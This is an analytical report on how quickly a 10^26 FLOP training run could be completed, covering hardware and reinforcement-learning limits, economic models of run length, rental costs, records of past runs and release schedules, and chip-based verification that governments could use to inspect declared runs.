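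For such a rack, the 2024 bandwidth formula gives an efficiency limit of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a three-month run, ten times the H100 figure. A 10^26 FLOP run would then take about two days on about 600,000 of the newer chips at 40% utilisation (own calculation, assuming 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per chip). The formula is very sensitive to these inputs. If the chips were twice as fast with the same network and memory, the limit would be 16 times lower. Still, the result suggests that the six-day figure is already out of date for a developer with the best hardware.

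Delays have also fallen, at least over short distances. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) presents new software for combining small results from several chips. On four GB200 chips, this took 2.37 microseconds, compared with 11.0 for a standard method, and the paper calculates a hardware minimum of 1.4. If the multiplication itself still takes 4.5 microseconds, the new figure would lower the latency limit for 10^26 FLOP from about five hours to under four (own calculation).

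However, Shen and colleagues tested only chips within one high-speed group, and a large run uses many more chips than that. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. The delay between two chips is seven times as long in different racks as in the same rack, 15 times as long in different zones of a building and 30 times as long in different buildings. Data parallelism is least affected by these delays because it needs only one round of exchanges per step. Chips that split each matrix more finely have to be close together. Meta's new communication software cut the time per step for its Llama 4 models by up to 12%, a useful gain but small compared with the uncertainty about batch size.

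Real clusters also lose efficiency at scales well below the model's limits. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) found that, in several production clusters, congestion and uneven network layouts often dominated performance once a job went beyond a few servers. The best-tuned systems do much better. Nvidia reports that going from 512 to 5,120 of its Blackwell chips kept 85% of the ideal speedup on a benchmark based on Llama 3.1 405B, so ten times the chips finished about 8.5 times as fast. The benchmark took ten minutes to reach a set quality target, so it is good evidence about communication but little evidence about a run that has to last for days.

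### Chip failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail. In ordinary training, all the chips have to work at the same time, so one broken chip can stop the entire run. Failures are common. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports about 44,000 failures on the company's training clusters in three months.

The best evidence at a relevant scale comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Meta and its collaborators. It reports that when about 100,000 chips trained in the ordinary way, each failure stopped work for about ten minutes, and only 44% of the time went into effective training. A new method divides the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group goes offline. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

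At 80%, the six-day run would take eight days, and at 44% it would take over 14 (own calculation). With 450,000 chips, failures would probably be several times more frequent than in Meta's cluster, so even 80% may be too optimistic. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters of up to 600,000 chips. Its method gives the same data to several groups of chips, so that others can cover for a group that fails. This cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with simply duplicating the work, but still needed two to three times the computing of a run without duplication. Failures therefore seem more likely to add days to a very fast run than to make it impossible, though they may make it much more expensive.

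### Waiting for answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own serial limit because the model writes each answer one token at a time. *Part II* (2025), which introduces the ROLL Flash training system, notes that extra chips speed up the computation of updates but only marginally reduce the wait for the longest answers.

These answers can be long. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote up to 32,000 tokens before answering. At 100 tokens per second, writing that many takes more than five minutes. A thousand updates that each wait for one such answer would take at least 3.7 days, however many chips the developer had (own calculation). Larger batches reduce the number of updates. In the Tencent experiment, they cut it from 120 to 6, which at this answer length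 would reduce the minimum wait from almost 11 hours to about half an hour (own calculation).

Models that work as agents can write much more, and Shen and colleagues mention programming and agent systems that may produce millions of tokens for one request. If a model had to write a million tokens in sequence for each update, a thousand updates would take 116 days at the same speed (own calculation). Actual training may need far fewer updates, or several copies of the model may share a task. But as developers train on longer tasks, the minimum length of a run could come to depend more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

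Even with shorter answers, waiting takes up much of the time. *DORA* (2026) reports that writing answers takes 50% to 80% of each step. Most answers finish early, and many chips then sit idle while the last few are written. *Seer* (2025) found that this final phase can take nearly half of the writing time. Based on these two figures, removing the final phase completely would make training about 1.3 to 1.7 times faster (own calculation).

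One remedy is better scheduling. *DARTS* (2026) describes a system that starts more problems than it needs, trains on the first answers to finish and saves the slow problems for a later batch. Another approach cuts off long answers and lets the model continue them after the next update. Asynchronous training goes further by having the model keep writing new answers while the training software updates it, so some answers come from an older version of the model.

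This removes much of the idle time, but the developer has to limit how old the answers can be, because stale ones can make training less stable or the final model worse. ROLL Flash sets such a limit. If answers may be up to eight updates old, eight updates can happen while the model writes one answer. This shortens the 3.7 days in the earlier example to 11 hours, and the 116 days to about two weeks (own calculation). A limit of one update is simple and widely used, but *Laminar* (2025) notes that training then still has to wait for the longest answers.

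Developers disagree about whether the gain is worth the risk. *Seer* reports that many prefer to wait for every answer because this makes training more reliable, and according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale projects still did so in mid-2026. DeepSeek, however, had switched to asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning by September 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the efficiency of writing answers "improved substantially". DeepSeek's system keeps a steady number of answers in progress. An earlier version often stalled on the slowest answer because it started a new problem only after the model had finished every answer to an old one.

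Other work tries to keep the speed without losing quality. *RollVerify* (2026) checks partly written answers and repairs them before the model trains on them. *Seer* discusses speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. This lowers the serial limit by speeding up each answer, and it doesn't use answers from an older version of the model.

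## Economic models of how long developers will train

The engineering limits would let a rich enough developer finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a week, while a patient one could spread it over years. Economic models are attempts to explain where between these extremes developers will settle. The best known, *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), examines how long a run can usefully last when a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods.

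### The best length for a fixed deadline

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants to do as much computing as possible by date T. Buying the chips at an early date S leaves more time to use them, but the same money buys faster chips later. If computing speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate g per year, the total computing done by the deadline is

F(S) = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

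where H₀ is the speed the money would have bought at time zero. Differentiating with respect to the starting date gives

dF/dS = H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

If chips improve at a rate g, a training run that must end by a fixed deadline gets the most computation when it lasts 1/g, whatever the deadline or the budget. Starting a day later makes the chips slightly faster for the whole run but loses one day of training. In a run longer than 1/g, one day is a small enough share of the total that the faster chips more than make up for it.

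Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that computing per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which makes the growth rate g about 0.28 and the best length for a training run 3.6 years. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to g.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
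| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The article's summary still gives a figure of less than three months for the case where all three improve, apparently left over from a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues corrected in 2023.

The shorter figures assume that the developer uses the same chips for the whole run. A developer can instead save a checkpoint, add newly bought chips and continue training. Rising budgets then give no reason to delay the start, because the developer can spend new money on chips whether or not the run has begun. If only chips and budgets improve, the best length returns to 3.6 years.

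Unlike chips, algorithms are largely fixed at the start of a training run. An analysis added in May 2026 covers a run that can take on new chips but not new algorithms, and gives a length of 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years under a fixed budget. When chips keep arriving, most of the computing happens late in the run, so a developer who starts a few months later loses little computing and can use a better training method throughout.

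The estimate for algorithms was the weakest input. It came from image recognition, where the computing needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI has since updated the model, using yearly improvements of threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips. This lowers the limit to 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. If training runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, the largest would reach this limit around 2027.

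Epoch AI left budgets out of the update because developers can add chips during a run. The 2026 analysis suggests that budgets still matter once algorithms are included. With the updated rates and the budget growth from the 2022 article, the 2026 formula gives a training duration of about 6.6 months (own calculation).

None of these limits is sharp. Counting better algorithms as extra computing, a run of length L gets gL × e^(1 − gL) times as much computing as a run of the best length. With the updated rates, a year-long run gets 6% less than the best run, an 18-month run 30% less, a 90-day run a third less and a nine-day run 91% less (own calculation).

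The last figure shows why the model can't predict how short a run will be. The model counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although the developer can use or sell them afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues note that the model does not apply to a developer who rents a small part of the available chips. Such a developer should wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many chips.

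### A test against past runs

In 2023 a student project mentored by Epoch AI researchers compared the model with records of past training runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs in its dataset had enough information for most of the comparisons. The longest run lasted six months, longer than the 5.4-month limit the model then gave for when everything improved at once, but within all the other limits.

The data did not support how the model says developers choose. If developers were trading training time against better chips, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs in the same year. The project found this pattern only in 2016, for which it had four runs. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available.

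Longer runs also got more computing per dollar of hardware. This is only weak evidence that most developers could have gained by training longer, because chips of a given price do more computing the longer they run. A simpler objection is that new chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually won't bring a better chip. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that hardware improves in jumps too unpredictable to plan around.

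The students were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe past decisions, but they still found its limits plausible. In a later comment, Sevilla maintained that the argument gives a sound upper limit of about a year, at least while chips and algorithms improve as fast as they have so far. Sevilla added that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

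The upper limit on training length can hold even if developers never consider it, because a run that lasts too long will be outperformed by one that started later with better methods. But for governments worried about very short runs, what developers lose by releasing late matters more than the upper limit.

### What speed costs at current prices

The 10^26 FLOP run needs about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly price of $2.74 from an index of completed rentals in mid-October, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The run would cost $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second (own calculation). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, so rents may have fallen since then.

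The trade-off between time and compute from the batch-size experiments shows how much speed a developer should buy. Let x be the batch size relative to the critical batch size, and v the value of finishing one day sooner. The rental bill is Cmin × (1 + x) and the run lasts Tmin × (1 + 1/x) days, where Cmin and Tmin are the lowest possible bill and duration. The bill plus the cost of waiting is lowest when

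x = √(v × Tmin / Cmin)

If the 90-day run uses a tenth of the critical batch size, as assumed earlier, Cmin is $173 million and Tmin is 8.2 days. We calculated the best choices below from these values, assuming a price of $2.74 per H100-hour and the same time per step in every case.

| Value of finishing a day sooner | Best duration | H100s | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 90 days | 32,000 | $190 million |
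| $1 million | 46 days | 70,000 | $211 million |
| $10 million | 20 days | 220,000 | $292 million |
| $100 million | 12 days | 700,000 | $549 million |

Shortening a training run from 90 days to 20 adds $102 million to its cost, or about $1.5 million per day saved. Shortening it from 20 days to 12 adds another $257 million, or more than $30 million per day saved, so a developer needs a very good reason to train for less than two weeks.

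As before, these cost estimates assume that enough connected chips can be rented at the going rate, and they leave out communication delays and chip failures. A large enough order would also push up the rental price.

### Renting, buying and moving chips

A developer that needs a large cluster only briefly may pay two to four times as much per year of use as one that signs a five-year contract. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that AI data centre capacity costs about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts.

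The long contract is cheaper by the hour but commits the developer to far more chip time than one run needs. Tencent is reportedly renting 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, at about $1.60 per chip-hour (Downing 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). Neither company has disclosed the type of chip. If the chips were as fast as H100s, they could finish the example run in 29 days for $111 million, using only 1.6% of the contracted chip time (own calculation).

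Buying is an even larger commitment. Excluding electricity and staff, building a megawatt of capacity costs about $50 million, the same as 15 months of rent at the short-contract price (own calculation).

The largest developers have already committed to years of chip purchases, so the cost of a fast run is mainly the value of the other work it displaces. The best recent evidence on that value concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Even the 12-day run in the table would use less than half a percent of those funds.

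Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Using the same filing, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of compute spending went to serving paying customers. Each dollar spent on computing for customers therefore brought in at least $6.70 of revenue. At a rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, this is about $18 of revenue per H100-hour, so diverting computing from paying customers for the whole example run would cost around $1.3 billion in revenue (own calculations, assuming that the 27% applies to the full $8.945 billion).

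This is an average, and the real loss could be much smaller or larger. A developer could reduce it by moving chips at night or slowing down the least profitable service. But a customer who can't get answers for a week may leave for good. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company still has to pay for its chips.

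The developer may not need to take any chips away from serving customers. At $2.74 per chip-hour, Anthropic's half-year expense would have rented about 750,000 H100s around the clock, at least 550,000 of them for work other than serving paying customers (own calculation). The 20-day run would need 220,000 H100s. If enough of the chips were connected and suitable, the company could do the run by postponing experiments and other internal work. The filing describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool", though chips pooled in the accounts may be of many kinds and spread over many sites.

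Anthropic also states that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company values chips used for research above the revenue they would earn from customers. If so, that revenue is a minimum estimate of what research time is worth to a leading developer, and the rental price is far too low an estimate. A rush would then harm such a company mainly by delaying its other research.

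### When a lead is worth the price

An earlier release is valuable mostly because models lose customers quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share.

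A trained model does not change, so its market share at any date depends on how it compares with its rivals then. A late release therefore loses the earliest weeks, when its share would have been highest. At the measured decline of about 7% per week, a ten-week delay costs half of the revenue a model would earn in a market of constant size. In a market growing as fast as OpenRouter's, about twelvefold a year, the same delay costs a fifth, because more of the revenue comes later (own calculation, ignoring the launch period).

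Finishing training in 20 days instead of 90 saves ten weeks and costs an extra $102 million. That is worthwhile for any model that would earn more than about $200 million to $500 million over its life, after the cost of serving it. Going from 20 days to 12 costs another $257 million but saves only 3% to 8% of lifetime earnings, so the model would have to earn somewhere between $3 billion and $10 billion to justify it (own calculation). Anthropic's revenue averaged $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. For a company of that size, saving ten weeks is clearly worth the money, and saving another eight days could be reasonable for its most important model.

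OpenRouter's buyers switch more easily than most, so these figures probably overstate the loss among large companies with long contracts. The loss also varies by type of work. A leading model's share halved in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation.

To give a developer a market advantage, saved training days must also lead to an earlier release. In a model of release decisions, Zhang, Zhang and Xu show that a developer with a fixed cost per release will hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one. A developer that is waiting for a larger improvement, or for safety tests, gains nothing in the market from finishing training a week earlier.

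### Races in which time matters

Besides commercial sales, a developer may gain a large reward from being first to some capability. Finishing a day sooner is then worth roughly the reward multiplied by the chance that a rival finishes on that day. If the reward is $1 billion and the rival is equally likely to finish on any of 60 days, each day is worth $17 million, and the best run in the rental example lasts about 17 days. If the rival's date is spread over a year, a day is worth $2.7 million and the best run lasts 31 days (own calculation). A developer should therefore pay more for speed when a rival is closer to finishing. If both respond this way, both pay more and neither gains a lead.

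Most formal models of AI races leave out how long developers choose to train. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is static. Each competitor chooses a level of safety, the highest score wins and no time passes. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds time as a number of development rounds. In each round, teams divide the market's benefits in proportion to their speed, and teams that ignore safety move faster.

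Newer models include a penalty for delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies one to a developer for every round in which it holds back a release. The penalty varies between developers and nobody can observe it directly, so the paper tries a range of values. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals learn of a firm's progress only when it deploys a system. A longer lag before deployment lets the firm build a larger lead before anyone can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly.

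Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to valuing time in terms of compute. In its model, three companies decide how much of their compute to devote to research while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. Each wants to get there first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy all three. This transition takes 18 months if the companies race, and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

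The 18 months is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. The result therefore shows what would have to be true if companies raced at this speed, but not that they will. The benefit of earlier profits and each company's disregard for the danger to others explain less than a tenth of the added risk that racing companies accept to save a month, so competition for the prize has to explain the rest.

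Extra computing power saves much less time in Gan's model than in a single training run. Doubling the share of computing power used for research from 25% to 50% shortens the period by about a fifth, from 22.1 months to 18, while doubling the chips can nearly halve the length of a run that is well below the critical batch size. One reason is that Gan assumes four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. Another is that computing power grows over time, so a company that goes slowly at first reaches the later stages with more chips.

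## Records of real runs and development schedules

A company the size of Anthropic could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in two or three weeks, but the largest runs on record took about three months. The final run uses only a small part of the computing needed to develop a new model, and the base model may be months old by the time the public can use it.

### The trend and its data

Epoch AI estimates that training runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold. It fitted a constant growth rate to the known or estimated training durations of 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. In its broader set of notable models, which goes back to 2010 and includes vision and game-playing systems, run length grew only 1.2-fold a year.

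Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This share is calculated with logarithms because growth in duration multiplies growth in the number and speed of chips. A 1.5-fold rise in duration accounts for 29% of a fourfold rise in compute (own calculation). Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A 1.4-fold rise in duration would account for only about a fifth of that growth (own calculation).

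If the trend continued, the longest runs would reach the economic limit of 8.6 months in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, because both the trend and the limit are uncertain. Once runs stopped lengthening, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster (own calculation). Epoch AI thinks they might do so by building clusters more quickly or by spreading a run over several clusters.

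The data behind the trend are weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Cottier and colleagues, who used the same database, found training times hard to establish because developers publish so little. They could more often estimate chip-hours, but the same total can come from a short run on many chips or a long run on few. Epoch AI's table gives one duration per model without marking which ones the developer disclosed, and round figures such as 100 days for Google's Gemini Ultra are probably approximate. If developers tend not to disclose unusually short or long runs, the trend will leave them out, and the interval won't reflect the omission.

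### What individual runs show

The table lists some of the runs in Epoch AI's data. The last column (own calculation) converts each run to H100s at 40% utilisation so that runs on different chips can be compared. Only Grok 3 and EXAONE 4.0 date from 2025, and the older runs are included as historical background.

| Model | Published | FLOP | Days | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 | 600 |
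| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 6,400 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 | 610 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 | 14,500 |
| MegaScale production run (ByteDance) | February 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 21 | 5,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 12,400 |
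| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 113,000 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 | 590 |

Actual chip counts were higher where they are known, because the chips were slower or utilisation was lower. OpenAI, for example, reportedly used about 25,000 older chips for GPT-4.

Falcon-180B took 180 days to train and ByteDance's run took 21, though both needed almost the same number of operations. Smaller runs differ just as much. DeepMind trained AlphaCode in six days, while Falcon-40B took 60 days with the same compute. Several of the longest runs in the data were by developers with fairly small clusters, so a run may be long only because the developer had too few chips.

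The largest runs do not seem to follow the overall trend. All six runs above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's table lasted between 89 and 104 days, although the biggest used 32 times as much compute as the smallest. Most of the lengthening happened earlier, from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 95 for GPT-4 in 2023. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute rose 17-fold while duration fell slightly, to 90 days. If duration had grown 1.4-fold a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. At the same growth rate from Grok 3's actual duration, runs would reach the economic limit only in spring 2028 (own calculation).

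Evidence on the leading models of 2026 is less direct. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, describes pretraining at the leading companies as typically a "multi-month run". Epoch AI's overview from November 2026 still lists longer training as one of three sources of growth in compute, alongside more chips and better chips, but it covers the whole period since 2020, so it is weak evidence about the last year. The best guess is that the largest pretraining runs have stayed near three months since 2023. Reinforcement learning may have lengthened total training time, but these records don't list it separately.

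### What the largest data centre could do

In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its chips are newer than the H100, and according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first 110,000 counted as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. At that ratio, the site probably has around 580,000 chips (own calculation).

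At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation, the whole site would need these times (own calculation):

| Run | Days on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 6.9 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20 |

Measurements on small systems support the assumed utilisation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per chip, or 37% of the 16-bit peak, when training DeepSeek's V3 model on 1,024 H100s. It reports 1,048 trillion per chip on 256 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. The calculation for Colossus 2 assumes about 1,010 trillion per chip, which is close to the GB200 result, but Colossus 2 is some 2,000 times larger than the GB200 system tested.

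Two days is also about the shortest time that the 2024 bandwidth formula allows for a 10^26 FLOP run at good efficiency on such chips, so the real run could easily take longer. The 10^27 FLOP run is further above its minimum duration. If failures cut effective training time to 80%, as in Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips, the two runs would take two and a half days and 25 days (own calculation).

A single developer may not get the whole site. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. With a third of Colossus 2, a developer would need about six days for 10^26 FLOP and 59 days for 10^27 (own calculation). Epoch AI also counts buildings a few kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no fast network connects them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a site can run many jobs at once. It gives only about an 80%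 chance that an estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The next four sites after Colossus 2 have between 769,000 and 1.02 million H100-equivalents each, and any of them could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in less than four days on the same assumptions (own calculation).

Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI computing site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. The largest site can now finish the same run in two days. Developers still do three-month runs because they have used the extra capacity to train bigger models. If a government sets a fixed threshold in FLOP and assumes that a run of that size takes months, the assumption will be wrong within a few years.

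Capacity at the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute has grown fivefold. If both rates continued and the largest run always used the same share of the largest site, runs would become 1.5 times as long each year (own calculation). Runs may therefore start lengthening again, even though the same clusters could finish today's models much faster. A developer could avoid this by giving the run more of the site or by linking several sites.

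### Final runs and the rest of the computing

Before a company commits to a final run, it tests ideas in smaller runs, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of the computing budget this work takes. They could do so because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

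The accounts give total spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting the FLOP for each released model into chip-hours, which they priced at $1.50 to $3.00 each. Because a company pays for computing some months before it releases a model, they matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024.

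| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Equivalent days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 35 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 45 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 82 |

The last column shows how long the final runs would have taken if each company had used all its R&D computing on them, one after another (own calculation, assuming that a dollar buys the same chip time for every purpose). OpenAI's would have taken about five weeks. OpenAI could have trained its models much faster in 2024 by interrupting its research, as long as its chips were connected well enough.

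These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the research on those models. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips are idle more during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

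Older estimates attributed a larger share of compute to final runs. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based largely on GPT-3 and two open models from 2022. Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times (own calculation). Some of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues aimed to count only what went into a single model, whereas Denain and Wu included all the company's research, even work that might only help a later model. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that experiments have become more important over time.

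A company that copies a leader's methods could skip much of the exploration. If it skipped all of it, it would need only a tenth to a quarter of the leader's compute (own calculation). Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this. MiniMax and Z.ai are both behind the leading companies. MiniMax puts a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a company that learns from others, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide error bars, the pattern could be due to chance.

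### From base model to release

Companies release new models more often than they do new pretraining runs. Shankar tried to identify which models share a base by asking each one multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. A model's accuracy falls around the date when its training data ends. Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, up to the test in August 2026, all lost accuracy at about the same date. Shankar infers that they came from one pretraining run that ended in late December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models appeared to share a base that was separate from GPT-5.5's and was finished around late February.

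The method assumes that pretraining ends soon after the date of the newest training data, and Shankar calls all the results estimates. They still help explain release dates that would otherwise be puzzling. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists the release of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. A company is unlikely to have pretrained a new leading model in the 24 days between them. The French company Mistral released three models between December 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of 104 and 43 days.

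The gap between a model's newest data and its release gives a rough upper limit on how long the company spent on training and testing after pretraining. For GPT-5.6 the gap was 143 days. It was about five months for Sonnet 5, three months for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13 months for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (own calculation from Jozefiak's dates). The gap may include some pretraining time if the company collected the data before the run began. A very long gap may also mean the company kept improving an old base model.

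A single date can be unreliable. Opus 5's published cutoff is May 2026, less than three months before its release, but in Shankar's test it showed no more knowledge of recent events than models with a January cutoff. One possible explanation is that Anthropic added newer material during later training, which would make the published date a poor guide to the age of the base model.

Safety testing has to fit into the same gap, along with reinforcement learning and preparations for release. These dates therefore show only the longest that tests on a finished model could have lasted. A short gap before release doesn't prove that testing was careless, because a company can also test checkpoints while training continues, or test a new version of a model whose base it already knows well.

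OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives one of the few figures for time spent on safety during development. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it attacked its research environments to find weaknesses, strengthened the environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards in smaller runs.

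Two weeks is about a tenth of the gap for GPT-5.6. A delay that long would be hard to notice in a development schedule of several months, but it would be longer than a 10^26 FLOP run on Colossus 2. The second delay is more interesting for governance because it came before the training it was meant to make safer. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. If so, a test just before release comes too late to deal with some of those risks.

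### Rules aimed at the final run

A government that could observe only final pretraining runs would miss most of the computing that companies use for research, as well as the reinforcement learning that turns one base model into several increasingly capable products. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in the United States, Europe and China assumed that AI would improve through ever larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining remains relevant. Shankar's results suggest that OpenAI finished a new base model in early 2026. But inspectors who checked that model only once, at the end of pretraining, would learn little about what it could do after several more months of work.

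A pause that stops only large runs has the same problem. Companies could keep testing ideas, preparing data and improving their existing models. When the pause ended, or one of them broke it, the final run might be the quickest part of developing a new model. Limiting experiments as well would slow this preparation, but inspectors would then have to distinguish thousands of small research jobs from ordinary commercial computing.

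A longer schedule also gives governments more chances to act. A developer can shorten pretraining to days by using more chips, but it still has to choose a design, prepare data, carry out later training and test the result. Records of the design and data work could reveal a planned run before it starts. The later training and testing could give outsiders time to examine the model, provided the developer doesn't start using it internally as soon as pretraining ends.

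## Inspecting a declared run before it ends

A government may inspect a training run to prove afterwards that the developer broke a rule, so that the threat of punishment deters others, or to stop the run before the forbidden model exists. Evidence that arrives a month late can still support a fine, but it can't help contain the model. As Shavit points out, the owner of a finished model can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer chips. Shortening a run makes a violation easier to prove but much harder to stop before the model is finished.

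### How chips could keep a record of training

Shavit's 2023 design is mainly a way to prove violations. It is meant to catch a forbidden run within a set time, such as 30 days, after the run ends. Chips log their activity, developers keep training records, and governments keep a register of who owns each chip.

During training, every chip holds part of the model's parameters in its memory. At random times, the chip's built-in software would briefly freeze the chip, save a copy of these parameters to the developer's storage and compute a hash of them, which is a short code that nobody can feasibly reproduce with other data. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust, so that the developer could not present different parameters later. The times must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each save.

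A fingerprint shows only that the chip held some set of numbers. To explain where they came from, the developer has to keep the training settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier one on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. It won't match exactly, because tiny differences between chips add up over many steps. The retraining would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the record passed without seeing the model or the data.

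Inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the register, then visit those chips or have the developer ship them to a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, read the logs and look for tampering.

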